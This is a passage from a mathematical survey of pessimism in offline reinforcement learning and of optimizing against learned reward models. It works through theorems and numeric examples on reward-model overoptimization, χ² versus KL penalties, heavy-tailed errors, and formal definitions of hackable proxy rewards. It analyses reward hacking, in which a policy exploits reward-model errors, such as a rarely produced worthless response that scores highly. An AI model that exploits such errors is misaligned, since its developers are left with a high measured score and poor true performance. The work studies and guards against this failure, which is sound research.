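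The lower bounds must hold for all the policies at once. Suppose one policy is worth 0.60, and the data cover it so well that its lower bound is 0.59. Another 999 policies are worth 0.50 each, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. A 95% lower bound for one of these policies alone is its estimate minus 0.164. But the highest of the 999 estimates is about 0.324 too high, so its lower bound is about 0.66, and the search picks a policy worth 0.50. A union bound over all 1,000 policies subtracts 0.389 instead, which lowers that bound to about 0.43, and the search picks the policy worth 0.60.

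Uniform validity is still a much weaker requirement than uniform accuracy. In the earlier example of an unseen state whose reward might be 0 or 1, no estimate could be accurate in both cases, but a lower bound that counts the reward as 0 is valid in both. If rewards are never negative, L(π) = 0 is valid for every policy without any data. The bound can be as low as necessary where data are missing, and a low bound affects regret only if every good policy has one.

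### Naive, uncertainty-aware and proximal methods

Buckman and colleagues apply their theorem to sequential problems in which a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is slightly below 1. Let μ(π) be a high-probability limit on the evaluator's error for policy π. A naive method estimates the environment from the data and plans as if the estimates were exact. Its regret is at most

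min over π of { V(π⋆) − V(π) + μ(π) } + max over π of μ(π).

Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems are often close to this worst case. Bad policies far outnumber good ones, and a typical dataset contains little information about most policies, so the naive method probably overrates some bad policy enough to choose it.

An uncertainty-aware method subtracts a penalty at each state, larger where the data are thinner. A setting α between 0 and 1 scales the penalty, and regret is at most

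min over π of { V(π⋆) − V(π) + (1 + α)·μ(π) } + (1 − α)·max over π of μ(π).

If μ is 0.02 at the best policy and 0.50 at the worst-covered one, using π⋆ in the minimum bounds regret by 0.52 at α = 0, 0.28 at α = 0.5 and 0.04 at α = 1. The bound never rises with α, because μ(π) can't exceed its maximum. Actual regret can rise, since a large penalty may rule out a good policy that the data barely cover. Buckman and colleagues expect the best α to lie between the extremes.

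A proximal method penalizes distance from the policy observed in the data. Buckman and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible error for every action, so the penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Suppose the logging policy takes action A, worth 0.50, 90% of the time and action B, worth 0.60, 10% of the time, for an average of 0.51. If a proximal method subtracts 0.20 per unit of probability moved, and moving from A to B gains only 0.10 per unit, the method keeps the logging policy even with unlimited data.

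### Gridworld and MinAtar experiments

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulated 8-by-8 grid with four possible moves, each of which had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. One experiment used 2,000 logged moves and varied the logging policy from random to optimal. Another used a logging policy that acted randomly half the time and varied the data from 1 to 200,000 moves. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

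The results matched the predictions. The naive method did poorly when a nearly deterministic policy had collected the data, and improved with more data or more varied data. The uncertainty-aware method did better than the proximal one, whose performance was close to, but somewhat better than, that of simply imitating the logged policy.

The penalties in these experiments were much smaller than the theorem requires. Spread evenly, 2,000 moves give about eight observations for each of the 256 combinations of position and move. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the theoretical penalty for eight observations is about 76 at each step, although a policy's total value can't exceed 100. Buckman and colleagues combined the constants into α and set it to 1 after a small manual search, which gives a penalty of about 0.35. They acknowledge that tuning α properly requires running policies in the environment,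 which isn't possible with a fixed dataset. The experiments therefore support penalizing uncertainty, but they don't test the guarantee.

They also trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They had no usable measure of a network's uncertainty, so they used a proximal pessimistic method. It performed as well as near-optimal logging policies, where the naive method did badly, and outperformed more exploratory ones. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, even though the naive method was nearly optimal on data from some mixtures of good and random play. Each setting had only three runs, and performance often varied widely during training.

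### Coverage of one good policy

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a number, C⋆, to measure how well the data cover the best policy. C⋆ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. With a single state, C⋆ is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data. The uniform guarantees in the previous section needed the data to cover every policy in the class, which would mean limiting this ratio for each of them.

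Even excellent coverage of the best action doesn't protect a search for the highest average. For any sample size of at least 500, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct problems in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and expected regret is still close to 0.3. Choosing the highest lower bound instead gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

regret ≤ 2·√(C⋆·ln(2A/δ)/N)

for A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and N independent records, provided N is at least 8C⋆·ln(1/δ). With 1,000 actions, 10,000 records and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.073 at C⋆ = 1.1 and 0.70 at C⋆ = 100. How often the data include the other 999 actions makes no difference. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simple linear model with five features and C⋆ = 10,000, for which the required dataset is enormous. It concludes that coverage usually limits learning from logged data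 more than the complexity of the model does.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to sequences of H decisions. Their method plans backward from the last step. At each step h, it estimates the reward plus the later value for each state s and action a, subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a), and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalties exceed the estimation errors for every state, action and step at once, then

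regret ≤ 2 · Σ_h (average of Γ_h over the states and actions that π⋆ reaches at step h).

The penalties must be valid for every combination of state, action and step, but they need to be small only for the combinations the best policy visits. There are far fewer combinations than policies. The earlier example has about 10^699 deterministic policies but only 5,000 combinations. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same kind of penalty for Q-learning, which updates action values one logged transition at a time without building a model of the environment.

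Jin, Yang and Wang assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. If K logged episodes of H steps each cover the features that the best policy uses, regret is at most proportional to d^1.5·H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors. The logs must come from the same environment, but the logged actions can follow any rule, including one that changes as data come in. They also prove that no method can improve on their general bound by more than factors of d and H.

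Jin, Ren and colleagues need no model of the rewards, but they assume known logging probabilities and a single decision per record. Their estimator uses importance weights, and R(π) is β times an approximate standard deviation of the estimate. β grows with the square root of the policy class's Natarajan dimension, a version of VC dimension for more than two actions, so a larger class still requires more data. If the logging policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least C in every context, regret shrinks like 1/√(Cn) with n records. The corresponding bound for choosing the policy with the highest estimate replaces C with the smallest probability of any action. If C is 0.5 and some irrelevant action has a probability of 0.001, that bound requires about 500 times as much data for the same guarantee.

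The constants are large, though. With two actions, a Natarajan dimension of 10, C = 0.5 and a million records, the regret limit is still about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, Jin, Ren and colleagues set the size of the penalty by cross-validation, and they report that pessimism helped in tests on 33 real datasets. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* proves the same 1/√n rate for objectives that account for risk, again assuming good coverage only of the best policy.

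*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) argues that worst-case regret alone gives no reason to prefer pessimism. When the number of trials of each action is fixed, pessimistic, greedy and even optimistic rules can all come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible worst-case regret. This is consistent with the coverage theorems, because a pessimistic rule does badly when the data barely cover the best action, and C⋆ is large in those problems. The case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting the data to contain good decisions, as the records of a competent hospital probably do.

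### How a wide bound becomes imitation

A lower bound can be valid but so loose that the estimates hardly affect which policy is chosen. In the example with actions A and B, suppose there are 9,000 records of A and 1,000 of B, and the average rewards equal the true values of 0.50 and 0.60. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, the lower bounds are 0.484 for A and 0.553 for B, so the search correctly picks B. If the margins are five times as wide, the lower bounds are 0.42 and 0.37, and the search picks A. As the margins grow further, the search ends up picking whichever action has the most records, regardless of the estimated rewards.

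Imitation can be a better choice than the lower-bound rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best action makes up more than half the data, the chance that imitation picks a different action falls exponentially with the number of records, N, while their regret bound for the lower-bound rule falls only as 1/√N. When the best action makes up less than half the data, imitation can fail completely. They prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases.

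With at least two contexts, the conflict disappears. For S contexts, the lower-bound rule has regret of order √(S(C⋆ − 1)/N) + S/N, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 contexts and 100,000 records, the expression equals 0.001 when the data come from the best policy and 0.033 when C⋆ = 2. The rule can be applied without knowing C⋆. But the penalty in this theorem is about 63 times as wide as Hoeffding's margin, so with this penalty the rule would choose A for the records of A and B above.

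### Weaker conditions on the evaluator

In sequential problems, the width of a lower bound usually depends on how well the data cover the policy, which depends on unknown features of the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a method for computing a lower bound without knowing those features. It uses a class F of candidate value functions, which assign a long-run value to each state and action. For each policy π, the method keeps the candidates that fit the logged transitions well enough, and L(π) is the lowest value that any of them gives to π. If F contains the policy's true value function, the method keeps that function with high probability, in which case L(π) is a valid lower bound.

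The resulting regret bound is proportional to √(C·ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n), where C measures coverage of the single comparison policy. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate gives a bound of the same form, but with C measuring coverage of the worst-covered policy in the class. Both bounds include the logarithm of the number of policies because the lower bounds must hold for all policies simultaneously.

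The method also needs weaker assumptions about F. F must satisfy Bellman completeness only for the comparison policy, meaning that one step of planning turns any function in F into another function in F. This makes that policy's lower bound tight. For every other policy, F only has to contain the policy's true value function, which makes the lower bound valid. When values are linear in known features, the data only have to cover the average features along the comparison policy's path, even if some states on that path never appear in the logs.

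The regret argument uses the lower bound's validity only at the chosen policy. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves directly, checking one state and action at a time, that its estimate is a lower bound for the policy it returns. How far the other assumptions can be weakened remains open. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of learning from logged data, says that no one has settled the case in which the class contains every policy's value function, the data cover one good policy, and a policy generated the data. Its author suspects that these conditions are enough. Requiring the class to contain only one policy's value function is provably not enough.

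### Lower bounds for neural networks

These theorems assume finitely many states, known logging probabilities, or a function class known to contain the true function. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues wrote that the only uncertainty measure available for neural networks was the trivial one behind proximal methods. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many later methods, including those that allow only logged actions, amount to planning for the worst case within some set of possible environments. Such a plan is guaranteed only if the set contains the real environment.

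A common substitute is to train several networks and penalize actions on which they disagree. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes such ensembles as the standard way to estimate uncertainty in deep networks. Buckman and colleagues consider the method poorly justified in theory. Networks trained on the same data can share errors, and an action they all overrate by the same amount gets no penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* also reports that staying closer to the reference policy during proximal training did not make later optimization safer.

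Some ensemble methods produce estimates below the true return in tests. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), the estimate followed the true return closely during training and stayed below it. The method trained ten models and used a pessimistic subset of five, although the best numbers varied between datasets. This is evidence that the estimate is a valid lower bound for the policies reached during training, which may include the final choice. It doesn't establish that the estimate would stay below the true return in a different search or on new data.

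*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) treats its penalty as an adjustment to the algorithm and notes that calling the result a lower confidence bound would require a further proof of calibration.

Systematic error makes valid bounds even harder to get, because a penalty that covers only random error gives a lower bound on V_∞(π), the value with unlimited data, and V_∞(π) may be above V(π). *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which studies how to train reward models, points out that the pessimistic rule requires knowing each policy's coverage and having an advance limit on how badly the model class can fit the true reward. A worst-case limit is always available, but if rewards and scores lie between −1 and 1, it allows an error of about 2.8, more than the full range of 2.

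## Theorems about optimizing against a learned reward model

A reward model's errors stay fixed once training ends, so theorists can take the average size of those errors as given and calculate how far a search can move from the reference policy π_ref before the errors outweigh the gains.

### One bad response in 1,000

Recall the worthless response that π_ref gives once in 1,000 draws and the reward model scores 1. If every other response is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.001, and best-of-N gives these results:

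| Draws (N) | Chance of returning the worthless response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.997 | 0.003 |

A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady improvement. The reward model's accuracy is the same in every row because it depends on π_ref, not N.

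### From average error to a bound for every policy

Fix a prompt and let e(y) = |r̂(y) − r⋆(y)|, so that the mean squared error ε² is the average of e(y)² under π_ref. For another policy π, write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), and assume that π_ref can produce every response that π can. Then

E_π[e] = E_ref[w·e] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

The equality reweights each response by how much more often π gives it, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. E_ref[w²] is the same as the average of w over π's own responses. Huang and colleagues use this average as their coverage coefficient, written C(π) here, so

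|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε·√C(π).

C(π) is 1 when π equals π_ref and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The χ²-divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, is (C(π) − 1)/2 in the convention Huang and colleagues use. The inequality therefore converts an error measured under π_ref into a limit for any policy whose χ²-divergence from π_ref is known.

This guarantee is uniform. Once the reward model is trained, ε is a single number, so there are no failure probabilities to add up, and the inequality holds for all policies simultaneously, however many there are. Among policies with C(π) at most 100, a reward model with ε = 0.01 is off by at most 0.1, and the highest-scoring policy has a regret of at most 0.2.

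The inequality is nearly exact when the errors are concentrated in rare responses. The reward error in Tang and colleagues' bound has the same form, and the earlier calculation showed that it is exact for a policy that always gives the worthless response. For a policy that gives that response 10% of the time and otherwise follows π_ref, the limit is 0.104 and the actual error is 0.1.

The bound also covers best-of-N sampling. The chance that a given response appears among N draws is at most N·π_ref(y), so w(y) never exceeds N and neither does C(π). The learned reward model therefore overestimates the best-of-N policy's reward by at most √(Nε²). In the example, this limit is 1 at N = 1,000, and the actual overestimate is 0.63.

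### What no method can achieve

Suppose π_ref produces each of two responses, A and B, once in 1,000 draws. The reward model scores both 0.5, but one of them is really worth 1. Every other response is worth at most 0.5. The developer can't tell from the reward model or the language model whether A or B is better. Any method will therefore return the better response at most half the time in at least one of the two cases, and its regret in that case is at least 0.25. Here ε is about 0.016 and the best policy has a coverage coefficient C of 1,000, so 0.25 is half of ε√C.

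Huang and colleagues prove a general version for any reference policy and any method of choosing a response. For any C⋆ from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient possible, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which

regret ≥ ¼·√(C⋆·ε²)

against some policy π⋆ whose coverage coefficient is at most C⋆. Extra computation can't reduce this regret, because the missing information is in neither model. A developer can lower it only with a more accurate reward model or a reference policy that gives good responses more often.

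### How best-of-N compares

Huang and colleagues also bound the regret of best-of-N. For rewards between 0 and R, once N is at least a constant times C(π⋆)·ln(R/ε),

regret ≲ R·C(π⋆)·ln(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The first term falls with N because more draws are likelier to include a response as good as those of π⋆. The second is the overestimate derived above. Take R = 1, C(π⋆) = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the constants and the logarithm. The sum is about 0.2 at N = 100 and about 1 at N = 10,000, which is as bad as regret can be.

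At the best N, the bound is proportional to the cube root of R·C(π⋆)·ε², up to a logarithm. Halving this bound requires cutting the mean squared error to an eighth, while halving the lower limit of ¼√(C⋆ε²) requires cutting it only to a quarter. The gap reflects a limit of best-of-N itself, because Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there is a problem with good coverage where its regret is of order √(Nε²), and another where its regret is of order ε^(2/3), again up to logarithms. The problem on which best-of-N does badly can differ from one N to the next, so for any particular prompt, some N might work well. But a developer who knows only the coverage and the average error can't choose an N that is guaranteed to do better.

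Best-of-N reaches the lower limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if C_max, the largest value of π⋆(y)/π_ref(y), is small. Rejection sampling turns draws from π_ref into a draw from π⋆ by accepting each one with a suitable probability that averages 1/C_max. The chance that all N draws are rejected is at most e^(−N/C_max), so N needs to be only a little larger than C_max.

The largest ratio can be much bigger than the average one. If π_ref gives a certain response once in a million draws, and π⋆ gives it once in 1,000 but otherwise follows π_ref, C_max is 1,000 while C(π⋆) is only about 2. When answers are either right or wrong, though, the two can be equal. If π_ref is right 5% of the time and π⋆ draws only from π_ref's correct answers, C_max and C(π⋆) are both 20. Huang and colleagues therefore expect best-of-N to do nearly as well as possible on such tasks.

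### A χ² penalty

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximizes the average learned reward minus β times the χ²-divergence from π_ref. Up to a constant, this is V̂(π) − (β/2)·C(π). A short argument shows why the penalty works. The geometric mean of two positive numbers is at most their ordinary average, so ε√C(π) is at most (β/2)·C(π) + ε²/(2β). Combining this with the change-of-measure inequality gives

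V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − (β/2)·C(π) − ε²/(2β).

The right side is a lower bound on the true value of every policy, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the penalized reward. By the argument for pessimism in the previous section, regret is at most the width of this bound at π⋆:

regret ≤ ε·√C(π⋆) + (β/2)·C(π⋆) + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C(π⋆) makes the upper bound 2ε√C(π⋆), which is within a factor of eight of the lower bound for any method. With C(π⋆) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the upper bound is about 0.063.

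The maximizing policy has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. InferenceTimePessimism draws N responses to estimate λ, then N more, accepting each with probability proportional to (r̂(y) − λ)/β, or never if that is negative. It returns the first accepted response, or one more random draw if it accepts none.

Huang and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies the same regret bound, up to constants, whenever N exceeds roughly R/β, ignoring a logarithm. Beyond that point, more draws only bring the sample's distribution closer to the target policy, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Actual performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. They also prove that any method using fewer than about 1/ε draws can have regret of order 1/N, so this procedure needs close to the minimum number of draws.

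The best β depends on ε and C(π⋆), which developers rarely know for an individual prompt. A badly chosen β weakens the guarantee, but unlike a badly chosen N in best-of-N, it doesn't become more harmful as the computing budget grows.

### Where a KL penalty falls short

RLHF normally uses a KL penalty, whose solution multiplies π_ref(y) by an exponential of r̂(y)/β. With a χ² penalty, the factor grows only linearly with the score. A rare response with a very high score can therefore gain much more probability under the KL penalty.

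Suppose 10% of a model's responses are worth 0.6, nearly all the rest are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores both groups correctly. One response in a million is worthless but scores 1. A policy that always gives a 0.6 response has a coverage coefficient of 10, and ε is 0.001, so the best χ² penalty guarantees a regret of at most 0.0063. The resulting policy gives the worthless response 0.13% of the time and has a true value of 0.599.

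With a KL penalty, the highest value any β achieves is 0.538, at β ≈ 0.051. A large β leaves the policy near π_ref, which has a value of 0.51. Setting β = 0.03 is enough to clearly favor the 0.6 responses over the 0.5 ones, but it also gives the worthless response 82% of the probability, which lowers the value to 0.10. Best-of-100 does much better, at 0.600, because it can't make any response more than 100 times as likely as it is under π_ref.

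KL divergence increases little when a policy moves probability onto very rare responses. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 10% gives a KL divergence of about 1.1 but a χ²-divergence of about 5,000. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in some cases, no choice of β gives a KL-regularized policy the χ² guarantee. They add that simulating the KL solution by rejection sampling can take a number of draws exponential in R/β.

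### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a more extreme failure, in which scores have no upper limit and their errors are heavy-tailed. A random variable is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, then for any target average learned reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from π_ref, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

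The proof moves a total probability of c/t onto responses that score above t, which raises the average learned reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the original chance of scoring above t. For heavy tails, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t. Suppose p = 1/t³, c = 10 and t is a million. The learned reward then rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If p were e^(−t), as it is for an exponential distribution, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 however large t was.

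Such a policy behaves like π_ref on all but one response in 100,000, so its true value hardly changes if the true rewards are light-tailed. The PAC-Bayes entropy inequality can't rule out such a policy, because its term ln E_ref[e^f] is infinite at any β when the error is heavy-tailed.

A χ² penalty prevents this particular failure, because moving the same probability produces a χ²-divergence of about 50 million. But the χ² guarantee requires a finite mean squared error. If the chance of exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, ε would be infinite, the same move would produce a divergence of only 0.05, and larger values of t would make it even smaller. Bounding the scores rules out infinite errors under either penalty, but the one-in-a-million example shows that a KL penalty can still do badly with scores between 0 and 1.

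If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimizing the learned reward also raises the true value. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each response by e^((X+V)/β), where V is its true value and X its error. This weight equals e^(X/β)·e^(V/β), so when X and V are independent, the error doesn't change how much the weighting raises V. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the policy's true value rises without limit as β falls, provided true values have no upper limit.

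The independence condition is hard to weaken. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward model is unbiased at every true value and has light-tailed errors. Yet extremely high scores come almost entirely from cases where V is between −1 and 1, so selecting for them never raises the average true value above 1.

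To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models. The scores of text written by a chat model looked approximately normal. For random strings of tokens, the results were normal for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, and a policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model but raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two reward models have light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

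### When the fitted reward converges but the policy fails

The theorems so far assume that ε is given. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) start from the human comparisons instead. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of d known features and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The standard fit picks the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Zhu and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, the error in the fitted score differences, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared, shrinks like √(d/n).

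Even so, the policy that picks the highest fitted score can fail no matter how large the sample is. In one constructed problem with four responses, this policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1.

Expected regret may not shrink even when the reward model's average error goes to zero. In an example with three responses, A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. Annotators make n comparisons, one between A and C and the rest between A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C wins its only comparison 27% of the time, in which case the fitted model scores C above A and the policy picks C. Expected regret is therefore about 0.27 however large n is. The average error over the compared pairs still goes to zero as n grows, because the pair A and C makes up only 1/n of the data.

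A pessimistic version solves the problem by valuing each policy at the lowest reward it gets under any set of parameters that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. This lowers C's value by a wide margin because C appears in only one comparison. In the four-response problem, regret falls like 1/√n. In general, regret is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy's features, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

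Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the width of a lower bound depends on where zero is set. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring each policy against a response that is common in the data. In the example, B is a good choice because the data give a precise estimate of the difference between A and B.

The theorem's constants grow quickly with the range of possible rewards. If one response is much better than another, annotators almost always choose it, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. When the limit on the size of rewards rises from 1 to 5, the theorem requires nearly 900 times as much data for the same error.

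Zhu and colleagues' result justifies keeping a policy where the comparisons are informative. They suggest that it justifies the KL penalty that keeps RLHF policies near the original model, π_ref. But their lower bound depends on which responses annotators compared, while the KL penalty depends only on how often π_ref produces a response. A response that π_ref produces often gets almost no penalty, even if annotators never compared it with anything.

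### Whether every policy needs an accurate score

A search over policies can succeed with inaccurate scores if the scores rank the policies correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. A tie on either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

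The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because none of the eight possible cleaning plans scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This proxy still undervalues every plan that includes the kitchen by 1. It also gives the same score to cleaning the attic and bedroom as to cleaning all three rooms, so optimizing an unhackable proxy can leave a regret of 1.

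If the robot can act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable even though the rewards are unchanged, because the policy set is larger. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy values them at 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set includes all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a single prompt, this follows because a policy's value is a weighted average of its responses' rewards. If neither reward is constant and r̂ does not equal a·r⋆ + b for some a > 0, some shift of probability between responses raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. The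 same is true when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered, because that set still allows small shifts in every direction. By contrast, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't order the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Language models are randomized policies, so nearly every reward model is hackable in this sense. But the definition doesn't depend on the size of the disagreement. A reward model accurate to within 0.001 everywhere is probably hackable, yet optimizing it leads to a regret of at most 0.002. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. The definition also treats a good policy with a low score the same as a bad policy with a high score, although a search is much more likely to find the bad policy.

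*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under π_ref, and it is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true reward than π_ref. Even a very high correlation does not prevent hacking if the search is unrestricted. In the one-in-a-million example, the correlation is above 0.999, but the proxy's optimal policy always gives the worthless response, so its true reward is 0, compared with 0.51 for π_ref.

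### Errors that do no harm

The effect of an error also depends on how the optimizer works. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy gradient, the usual training method in RLHF, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to raise its average score. In their simplest setting, there is one prompt and each response has its own adjustable parameter, which changes at the rate

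π(y) · (r̂(y) − V̂(π)).

A response's own term in the policy update raises its probability only if the response scores above the current average, and changes it slowly if the response is rare. A wrong score therefore usually does little harm if it is below the policy's initial average, unless the response is actually among the best. It also usually does little harm if the initial policy almost never gives that response.

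A misscored response that is rare enough to be harmless in a short training run could dominate a longer one. Suppose the policy chooses between a correctly scored response worth 0.5 and a worthless one that scores 1. Under this equation, if the worthless response starts with a probability of one in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 units of training time to reach a probability of one half. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about a million units. Shang and colleagues' theorem reflects this, since the initial probability it allows for a misscored response shrinks exponentially with training time. Best-of-N can select the same response as soon as it appears in a draw.

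Some errors speed up learning. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth −1. When the mediocre response starts out much more common than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre response and then stalls, because the best response has become too rare to affect the updates. Scoring the mediocre response −1, an error of 1.8, lets the policy move directly to the best response. They prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer at the start. An optimizer that always found the highest-scoring policy would not benefit from this error, since it would choose the best response under either reward.

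They found a similar effect when training a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. This didn't happen for every such pair, and in some cases only partial credit worked.

Shang and colleagues also used the theory to revise their measure of reward-model accuracy. The revised measure ignores a ranking mistake if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since the theory treats such mistakes as harmless. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and treated a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement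 stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is not yet enough to identify a good reward model in practice.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem from the designer's side. A designer gives an agent a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, and the agent, which knows its environment, finds the policy that maximizes it. Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable. Their answer is

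information ≥ (1/p) · KL(v ‖ u),

where KL(v ‖ u) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with chances v and u of landing heads. Here v is the lowest acceptable average true reward. The number u is roughly the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for its variability. The number p measures attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The largest of these chances is p.

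The factor 1/p comes from the designer's ignorance of the environment. In a simplified case, the possible outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must give its highest score within each group to an acceptable outcome. This requires KL(v ‖ u) of information for each group, or KL(v ‖ u)/p in total.

If v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the KL divergence is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A human choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so this requires at least 4 million comparisons, a large but not impossible dataset. With p at one in a trillion, the minimum rises to 4 trillion comparisons. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover the contingencies. The claim that safe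 objectives are impractical depends on those figures, which are illustrative rather than measured.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one. Reward models are useful because they generalize between similar cases, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form known groups with equal rewards, and p is the attainability of a whole group. They argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

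That argument is the weakest part of the case. If a group contains 10 million outcomes and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one of them. Then p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. Because p is the attainability of the most attainable group, one broad group that an agent can reliably reach, such as "nothing important changes", is enough to make the bound small. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, but people's preferences may well depend on what they think is possible.

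Marklund and colleagues show that limiting the search can make even a poor proxy useful. They penalize the KL divergence between the agent's distribution over policies and a uniform distribution over the best policies available without any information. If the policies sometimes differ in true value, some combination of proxy and penalty gives a better result than those uninformed policies, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right penalty.

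All these results concern a proxy fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could start with less information if it asked the designer about uncertain outcomes as they arose, but they leave to future work the conditions under which this would prevent catastrophe.

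## Experiments that measure reward-model overoptimization

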